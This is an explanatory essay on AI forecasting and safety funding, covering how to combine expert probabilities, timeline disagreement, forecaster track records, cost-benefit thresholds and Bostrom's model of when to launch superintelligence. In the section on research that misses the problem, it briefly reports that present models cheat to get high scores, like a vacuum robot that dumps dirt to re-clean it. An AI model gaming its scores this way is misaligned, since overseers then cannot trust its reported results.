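The plain average is more than twice the geometric mean because it depends on differences in percentage points, while the geometric mean depends on ratios. Chen's 27% makes up nearly nine-tenths of the plain average. If Ana divided her estimate by 1,000, the plain average would fall only from 10.1% to 9.6%, but the geometric mean would fall from 4.5% to about 0.5%. If she cut it to zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, so one dogmatic expert could overrule any number of others.

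The plain average is the right method for a planner who thinks that one of the three people has the correct picture and that each is equally likely to be the one. The geometric mean is easier to defend when everyone has seen much the same evidence and their answers differ because of errors in weighing it. It also has the advantage that if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too.

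In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled geopolitical forecasts by, in effect, taking the geometric mean of the odds and then moving the result further from 50%. This was more accurate than the plain average. But those questions had answers within months, and nobody can run a similar test on forecasts of global catastrophe.

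Another problem with the geometric mean is that it depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. The 4.5% comes from using only two, "disaster" and "no disaster". If the planner instead uses three (no arrival, arrival without disaster, and arrival with disaster), taking the geometric mean of the three people's probabilities for each and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives an 8.0% chance of disaster. The plain average is 10.1% either way.

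The planner could also average the answers to each question separately and then multiply the averages. The average chance of arrival is 61.7%, the average chance of disaster given arrival is 20.7%, and the product is 12.7%. This exceeds the plain average because it separates each person's two estimates. Ana combines a low chance of arrival with a high chance of disaster, and Ben does the reverse. Multiplying the averages gives the same result as averaging the products of all nine pairings of an arrival estimate with a disaster estimate. Four of those pairings give 27%, including Ben's arrival estimate with Ana's disaster estimate, a combination neither of them believes.

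Separate averages make sense if the questions need different expertise and people's answers are unrelated. A funder might reasonably get arrival estimates from people who study computing power and disaster estimates from people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. But suppose Ana expects human-level AI to require an unfamiliar kind of machine, and thinks that unfamiliarity would make it dangerous. Her two answers then depend on each other, so it makes no sense to combine her 30% with Ben's 90%.

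The chance of disaster given arrival needs similar care. If human-level AI arrives within 30 years, that will be evidence against Ana's general picture, because she gave it only a 5% chance. A planner who treats the three people's views as rival pictures of the world should then give hers less weight. Dividing the average chance of disaster by the average chance of arrival does this, and gives 10.1% / 61.7% = 16.4% instead of 20.7%.

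### Ord's case for wide distributions

The same problem arises with dates. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide probability distribution, rather than a choice between "short" and "long" timelines. He reasons mainly that nobody should be confident of a narrow range of years when so many intelligent, informed people disagree, because that would mean thinking it very unlikely that some of these peers see things more clearly. Ord adds that many of the experts are themselves very uncertain, even those with a reputation for firm views.

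Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

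Ord's own distribution is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting when "transformative AI" will arrive, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Some experts are more certain. In February 2025, Dario Amodei thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. But Ord's argument does not depend on every expert having a wide distribution, because combining narrow distributions from experts who disagree also produces a wide one.

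Suppose three experts have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each is 80% sure of being right to within about four years. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives a combined 80% range of 2028 to 2052. Using the geometric mean instead gives a range of 2036 to 2044, the same as the middle expert's, even though the other two experts each gave that range about a 2% chance. Ord's conclusion therefore depends on using something like the plain average. The plain average seems right here, since the experts disagree about how AI works and not just about how to weigh the same few facts.

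Ord's argument could lead planners to defer too much, because the result depends on who counts as a peer. A planner who adds several sceptics to the list moves the combined date later without learning anything about AI. Part of the spread also comes from differing definitions of AGI. Mixing the experts' distributions turns those differences into apparent uncertainty about the future, so the combined distribution is too wide for any single definition.

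Deferring to experts can also make people slow to respond to direct evidence. Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed a good deal since Ord wrote. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance in 2027 below 50% and thinks many of those who changed their minds in November had failed to respond to earlier evidence. Anyone still using an average of older forecasts would also be responding too slowly to evidence.

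Someone with a wide distribution can still update on new evidence. Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence twice as likely if AI arrives early as if it arrives later would raise those odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Kokotajlo's revisions also support wide ranges. If new evidence can move a leading forecaster's median by more than a year within a few months, a range only two or three years wide was probably too narrow.

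### How accurate have forecasts been?

A planner can weight forecasters unequally if some have a better record than others. In the classic review, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. The predictions contradicted each other widely, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The predictions still contradict each other, and since at most one date can be right, most of them must be wrong.

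Short-range forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had predicted AI progress during 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measured at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
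| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cybersecurity puzzles (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were generally accurate about test scores but much less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Companies earned almost twice as much as expected, and the public worried less than expected.

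Groups with less interest in AI have mostly underestimated its progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI's progress on several tests. In the same tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%. Their errors on the tests are a reason not to prefer this figure merely because superforecasters predict elections and wars well, though those errors do not show that it is too low.

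The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake in late 2025. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so that score meant five correct answers.

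Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

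Progress has also been somewhat slower than the scenario *AI 2027* described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, though they published every prediction and result.

These records justify moving the median expert's dates somewhat earlier, but not as far as the company leaders' dates. It is hard to say how much earlier, because most of the scored forecasts cover a period of unusually fast progress, whereas Herbert Simon and other early researchers expected progress too soon. A forecaster can also predict test scores correctly but be wrong about what they mean.

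### A Millennium Prize problem as a test

The outcome of one longer-range forecast is now known. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

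AI solved one of the problems within a year. The problem is whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settles one of the official forms of the problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that another model took 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs.

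The result favours the experts who gave high figures, but one event is only limited evidence. An expert who said 81% gave an AI solution by 2040 a probability 2.7 times as high as one who said 30%. A planner who had trusted the two equally should now favour the more confident one by 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance that the higher figure was the better guide. The result does not show that the median of 60% was too low, because events with a 60% chance happen more often than not.

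The early date is stronger evidence that most people expected too little. According to Todd, the median respondent to the December 2024 survey of AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd himself gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. On a similar question, the median forecast of 17 people at Metaculus (2024) was December 2035, although they were predicting when a journal would publish the proof, which normally happens some time after it is found.

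The question's rules make the panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 harder to judge. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. That forecast will almost certainly score well even though AI found the proof in 2026, while someone who gave 50% because they correctly expected AI to find a proof quickly will score badly.

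Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. He relied heavily on an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland suspected that some other forecasters had never seen it. If so, they were not his peers in the philosophers' sense, and the sensible response was to show them the statement rather than average their figures with his.

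The experts' reasons are as informative as their numbers. Many who gave high forecasts cited Hassabis's statement, which press reports had linked to Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and roughly right about the date, but wrong about the company. Those who gave low forecasts often said the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce. The AI systems did have human ideas to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one whose speed became infinite. Their version needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth.

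The sceptics may therefore have been right that AI struggles to invent an approach like this, but mistaken in thinking it would have to invent one to solve the problem. A planner should trust them less about how soon AI will finish hard work that people have started, but the result is weaker evidence against their view of what AI can invent.

### When a forecast is not a probability

A planner also has to check that the figures are probabilities. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the panel considered three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but the experts had been asked to estimate what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best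 description of what had happened.

A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. One expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the panel to recognise it unanimously if it happened, and never to choose "rapid" otherwise. Another might be certain that progress will not be rapid, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%. In general, if *p* is the expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share that would choose it if it did not, then

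predicted share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The survey recorded only the predicted share, so nobody can work out *p* from it.

After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording of its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to make clear that panellists were choosing the closest of three descriptions. Even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Someone who expected less progress than that still had to predict votes for the same three options.

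The correction cannot fix errors in the answers themselves. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so some of the answers behind the 23% may be predictions of votes while others are ordinary probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the panel's votes because votes can be counted and used to score the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Critics suggested also asking for a direct probability, which would show what each expert believes while keeping the scoring. The institute's eighth survey did ask for a probability, but it was still about the panel's verdict on AGI. An expert who expects AGI to arrive but most of the panel to deny that it has would therefore give a low figure.

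## How likely must disaster be before research on it is worth doing?

Ana puts the chance of disaster at 1.5%, and a funder who averages her estimate with Ben's and Chen's gets about 10%. To decide whether to pay for research, the funder also needs to estimate what the research costs, how much harm a disaster would do, and how much of the risk the research would remove.

### The insurance argument

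In their 2015 agenda, Russell and colleagues compare safety research to home insurance. They argue that the relevant probability "need not be high, merely non-negligible" for a modest investment to make sense.

Russell and colleagues mean the probability that researchers will build AI with human-like breadth, not the probability of disaster. They think few people would confidently call this chance negligible, because confident denials have a poor record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Two hand-picked examples can't show how often sceptics are wrong, and Herbert Simon's forecasts were too optimistic. But the argument requires only that nobody can rule out success, and the examples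 do show that an eminent expert's denial isn't enough to rule it out.

Safety research is only loosely comparable to insurance. Insurance compensates the owner after a fire but doesn't make the fire less likely, and nobody could compensate humanity for extinction. Safety research is more like a smoke alarm, and a buyer should ask whether the alarm works. Research can fail, whereas an insurer will almost certainly pay a valid claim.

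### Working out the threshold

A formula can replace the word "non-negligible" with a number. Let *p* be the probability of disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *c* the cost of a research programme and *r* the fraction of the risk that the programme would remove. The expected loss is *pL* without the programme and *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with it. The difference, *prL*, is the programme's expected benefit, so the programme is worth its cost when *prL* is greater than *c*, which means

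p > c / (rL)

Suppose the programme costs $100 million, a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and the research would remove 0.1% of the risk. The threshold is then 1%, and Ana, Ben and Chen should all approve. If the research would remove only 0.01% of the risk, the threshold is 10%, and only Chen should approve.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected benefit if research removes 0.1% of the risk | Expected benefit if it removes 0.01% |
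|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5% | $150 million | $15 million |
| Ben | 1.8% | $180 million | $18 million |
| Chen | 27% | $2.7 billion | $270 million |

Ana's and Ben's answers change with how well they expect the research to work, even though their views about AI stay the same. Ana should approve any $100 million programme that she expects to remove at least one part in 1,500 of the risk, whereas one part in 27,000 is enough for Chen. A researcher who wants Ana's support could therefore show her evidence that the research is effective, instead of trying to persuade her that human-level AI is coming.

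Russell and colleagues say the chance of building human-level AI need only be non-negligible. Under the formula, whether they are right depends on how likely disaster would be after arrival. With a threshold of 1%, someone who puts the chance of disaster after arrival at 30% should approve the research if the chance of arrival is above 3.3%. Ben puts the chance of disaster after arrival at only 2%, so he should approve it only if the chance of arrival is above 50%. The insurance argument is therefore much stronger for people who think human-level AI would be dangerous than for optimists.

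A loss of $10 trillion is low for a global catastrophe. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so $10 trillion corresponds to about one million deaths. The death of everyone on Earth would be about 8,000 times worse, so the probability of disaster needed to justify the research would be about 8,000 times lower.

### How much could spending achieve?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to a whole country, counting only the lives of people already alive. In his main case, there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year of national income would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that getting rid of the removable part would be worth 60% of a year's income to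 the population. It makes sense to spend something if

(share of the removable risk that a year's income would remove) × (years available) × (value of removing it, in years of income) > 1

In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income every year. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

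Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks of disaster from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. Even 1% would be more than $310 billion a year in the United States, according to Gilson (2026), who quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

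Jones's conclusion depends on how effective the spending would be, and he has no measurements of that. His simulations treat every level of effectiveness from useless to almost perfect as equally likely. Someone who thinks safety research rarely works would give more weight to the low levels and would more often find that the best amount to spend is zero.

People's estimates of the risk may also be linked to their estimates of the value of research. Someone might think disaster is likely because the technical problem is nearly impossible to solve, and so expect research to remove little of the risk. A funder who adopts Chen's 27% should therefore also ask what Chen thinks research can achieve. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that the attention people give to a risk should be proportional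 to how useful the attention would be, not to the size of the risk.

### Very small probabilities

The threshold falls as the loss grows, so it may seem that anyone could justify spending on any disaster by describing it as bad enough. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely Pascal thinks repayment is, the mugger can raise the offer until handing over the wallet has a positive expected value.

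The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the same worry with Conn. He imagined a disaster that would affect everyone in the world but had only a 0.000001% chance of happening (one in 100 million), and warned that such large losses would "break the formula", but they don't always. At $10 million per life, the death of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected loss would then be $800 million, and research that removed 0.1% of the risk would be worth $800,000, which is not an absurd amount to spend.

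The results become much stranger when the loss includes everyone who might ever live. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The claim assumes at least 10 million billion future lives. Häggström wrote years ago that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking it literally.

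A planner can avoid this problem by counting only people alive today, as Jones does. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, so democratic governments cannot use it to set policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

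A planner could instead ignore any probability below some cut-off, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). But then the answer depends on how the planner divides up the risk. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance of striking on any given day has about a 1.1% chance of striking within 30 years. A planner with a cut-off of one in 100,000 would ignore it when assessing each day separately, but not when assessing the 30 years as a whole.

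In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every way to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous rewards has an implausible consequence. Suppose a person is certain to receive one good year of life. Someone offers to lower the chance very slightly and multiply the reward by a huge number, which seems like an improvement. After accepting enough such offers, the person has almost no chance of receiving anything. Anyone who thinks this final gamble is worse than the certain year must either reject one of the offers, however generous, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

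AI planners can mostly leave this debate to philosophers, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are not that small. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38% to extinction. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States lost nearly 4% of its national income responding to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

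The chance that one programme prevents a disaster is much lower. For Ana, a programme that removes 0.1% of the risk has about a one-in-67,000 chance of preventing disaster. But people wear seat belts on journeys with a much smaller chance of a fatal crash. And a hundred such programmes whose effects added up would together have about a one-in-670 chance of preventing disaster. A funder who rejected each programme because its own chance was too small would lose that combined benefit.

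### Other uses for the money

A programme can pass the threshold and still be a poor choice, because the formula compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose a funder could instead spend the money on medical research that brings $3 of benefit for every dollar. The safety programme would have to do at least as well, so the threshold would rise from 1% to 3%. Ana's estimate implies a benefit of $1.50 per dollar and Ben's implies $1.80, so both should choose the medical research. Chen's implies $27, so Chen should choose the safety programme.

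Money spent on preventing one disaster is also unavailable for preventing others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe it faces, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. For example, a country might reasonably give up 30% of its income to prevent any one of four catastrophes, but it can't give up 120% to prevent all four. Showing that research on AI is worthwhile therefore doesn't show that it should take priority over research on pandemics or nuclear war.

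The computer scientist Dan Weld told Conn that he supports some research on human-level AI but worries that it distracts people from nearer dangers. His example was Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes, though the system was far less intelligent than the best AI of the time. Weld wanted more work on machines that can explain what they have learned, because people will need those explanations long before human-level AI exists.

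Disaster can be less likely and still justify research if that research also helps with present-day systems. If benefits to medicine or finance recover half the cost of a $100 million programme, the reduction in long-term risk has to justify only the other $50 million, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%.

### Preparing too much or too little

People who favour early action often argue that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation may be chaotic. Even if it doesn't arrive until 2050, they write, early preparation will still have produced skilled staff and better ways to test and monitor AI.

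A second formula makes the argument precise. Let *F* be the cost of preparing for a disaster that would not have happened, and *M* the net loss from failing to prepare for one that does. Preparing is the better choice if

p > F / (F + M)

If failing to prepare would cost 99 times as much as preparing unnecessarily, the threshold is 1%.

Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. One mistake is to overestimate *M* by counting all the harm a disaster would do, when preparation might have prevented only a small part of it. If *M* includes only the harm that preparation would have prevented, minus the cost of preparing, the formula gives the same answer as c / (rL).

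Planners can also set *F* too low. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed or premature regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. But most of them come from regulation. A research grant costs the funder money and does little harm to anyone else, so the argument from unequal losses supports research more strongly than it supports restrictions.

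### Research that misses the problem

Research that starts early may be about the wrong kind of machine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that safety researchers cannot study the systems that matter most until human-level AI exists. Before then, they can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know which designs will matter.

The 2015 agenda had mixed success in anticipating the problems of today's models. Russell and colleagues discussed how to prove that a self-modifying system will remain reliable, including a difficulty that arises from Gödel's theorem. That work has had little application to today's leading models, which are neural networks that nobody knows how to verify in this way. But they also gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its dirt onto the floor and cleans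 it up again. Present models that cheat to get high scores have essentially the same fault.

If a programme has a 50% chance of turning out to be irrelevant, its expected effect is half as large and the 1% threshold rises to 2%. Ana and Ben should then reject it. This is partly a reason to favour research on problems that would arise in many kinds of system. It may also be a reason to wait for better evidence, although waiting has drawbacks too. Even if the research turns out to be irrelevant, some of the money is still useful because it trains people who can later work on the right problem.

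### Research that makes things worse

Safety research could also increase the risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety method, but it made language models much more useful to customers. This gave companies a stronger reason to invest in them, which may have brought dangerous systems closer.

Research can also change how much risk developers take. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more. The model therefore suggests that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

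For example, suppose a developer will not release a system that has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. Its newest system has a 20% chance, so it keeps the system in the laboratory. Then safety researchers reduce the danger to 8%, and the developer releases it. The research made the system safer but raised the risk to humanity from almost zero to 8%. If the developer had intended to release the system anyway, the same research would have cut the risk from 20% to 8%. Whether the research helps depends on what developers would do without it.

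A funder can include this possibility in *r*. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk and a 20% chance of adding the same amount. On average it removes 0.06%, so the threshold for a $100 million project is about 1.7%, which means Ben should approve it but Ana should not. If a project is harmful on average, no probability of disaster is high enough to justify it, and Chen should oppose it more strongly than Ana or Ben.

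This is a reason to choose projects carefully, not to reject safety research as a whole. A test for whether a model is deceiving people probably speeds up AI less than a method that makes models more useful. A funder can also ask whether companies would pay for the work anyway. If they would, a grant adds little safety, and probably little danger.

### If a good result seems certain

Someone who is certain that superintelligence will be good would think no safety programme worth doing, and would see research that delays the technology as harmful. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year might lead to nearly as many deaths as the Second World War.

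That argument applies only to research that causes delay, and much safety research doesn't. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption of certainty. Someone who raised their estimate from zero to just over 1% should approve the $100 million programme that removes 0.1% of the risk.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and calculates how much risk the patient should accept. His model includes only people alive now.

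In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

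(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The second version allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p₀* be the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, *m₀* the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m₁* the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *s* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The best time to wait is

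t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. (If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *s* is −ln(1 − *g*).)

In effect, people should wait until another year of safety research would save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19%. Another year would lower it by roughly two more percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would cancel out the gain.

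Bostrom gives the best waiting times for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
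| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, the work is soon finished, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

This model covers what to do once superintelligence is possible. Ana and Chen both put the chance of disaster after it arrives at 30%, so they would give the same advice. If by disaster they mean that everyone dies, and the risk falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about four and a half years before launching. Ben, who puts the chance at 2%, should launch immediately.

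The best time to wait before launching superintelligence depends on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year goes from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the wait falls back to zero. A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would also make people more willing to wait. Bostrom suggests that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

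A more detailed version divides the wait into two stages. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after human-level AI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He expects a very productive period of weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. In many cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full release. If safety tests are available, basing the length of the pause on their results is better still. But Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects. He also says his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

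Under the model, people who want superintelligence soon have a strong reason to fund safety research. If the initial risk is 50%, raising the rate at which it falls from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best wait before launch from 9.4 years to 3.9, so fewer lives are lost to delay. It also lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 3%.

Jones's 2025 lecture slides show that the risk of extinction people would accept from AI depends heavily on whether AI is assumed to save lives. Jones considers an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Someone with a fairly high tolerance for risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction for that growth, while a more cautious person would accept 2% or less. If the AI would also halve the death rate, even the cautious person would accept about 25%.

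Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom's model gives no weight to future generations and counts the length and quality of people's lives but little else that they want. Many people, for example, want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, although he offers no survey to support this. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom does not discuss.

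Bostrom says he has left out future generations and that choosing the best date would require considering other important factors. In a 2003 paper, he found that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. A planner who cares about future generations therefore shouldn't rely on the waiting times in the 2026 model. The model's case for faster safety research is still useful, because a lower risk at launch benefits future people as well as those alive now.

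## How should effort be divided between scenarios?

A funder who has decided to pay for safety research still has to choose which future to prepare for. Human-level AI might arrive within a few years, in the 2030s or after 2045, and research that suits one of these dates may be of little use at another. Uncertainty about the date isn't enough to justify hedging, which means putting some effort into scenarios that seem less important so that the plan doesn't fail if one of them comes true.

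Suppose a funder gives early arrival a probability of 0.3, middle arrival 0.4 and late arrival 0.3. The funder also estimates each scenario's leverage, or how much good a unit of effort does if that scenario comes true. The funder puts leverage at 2 for early arrival, because the world would be less prepared, and at 1 for the other two. A unit of effort spent preparing for early arrival then has an expected value of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 for middle arrival and 0.3 for late arrival.

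If returns are constant, so that each million does as much good as the one before, the same comparison holds for every million. The whole budget should then go to work on the early-arrival scenario, even though the funder thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will arrive later.

### Why diminishing returns justify a hedge

Returns usually diminish, meaning each added unit of effort achieves less than the one before. One reason is that a sensible funder pays for the best projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that returns also diminish because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose a solution is equally likely to need 10 to 100 researcher-years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance of success from zero to one third and takes 90 researcher-years.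 Raising it to two thirds takes another 900, and reaching certainty takes another 9,000.

In this example, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort. If the funder spends x₁, x₂ and x₃ on three scenarios with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and leverages L₁, L₂ and L₃, the expected value is

V = p₁L₁ ln(x₁) + p₂L₂ ln(x₂) + p₃L₃ ln(x₃)

An extra dollar for scenario 1 adds p₁L₁ / x₁, and the same pattern holds for the others. If a dollar would add more in one scenario than in another, the funder can do better by moving it there. The best division is the one where no such move helps, so pL / x must be the same for every scenario. Each scenario's share of the budget is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage:

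share of scenario 1 = p₁L₁ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃)

For early arrival, this is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46%. Middle arrival gets 31% and late arrival 23%. Other assumptions about how quickly returns diminish give other shares:

| How returns behave | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four times the effort achieves twice as much | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| Logarithmic | 46% | 31% | 23% |
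| Each doubling of effort halves the remaining shortfall | 40% | 32% | 28% |

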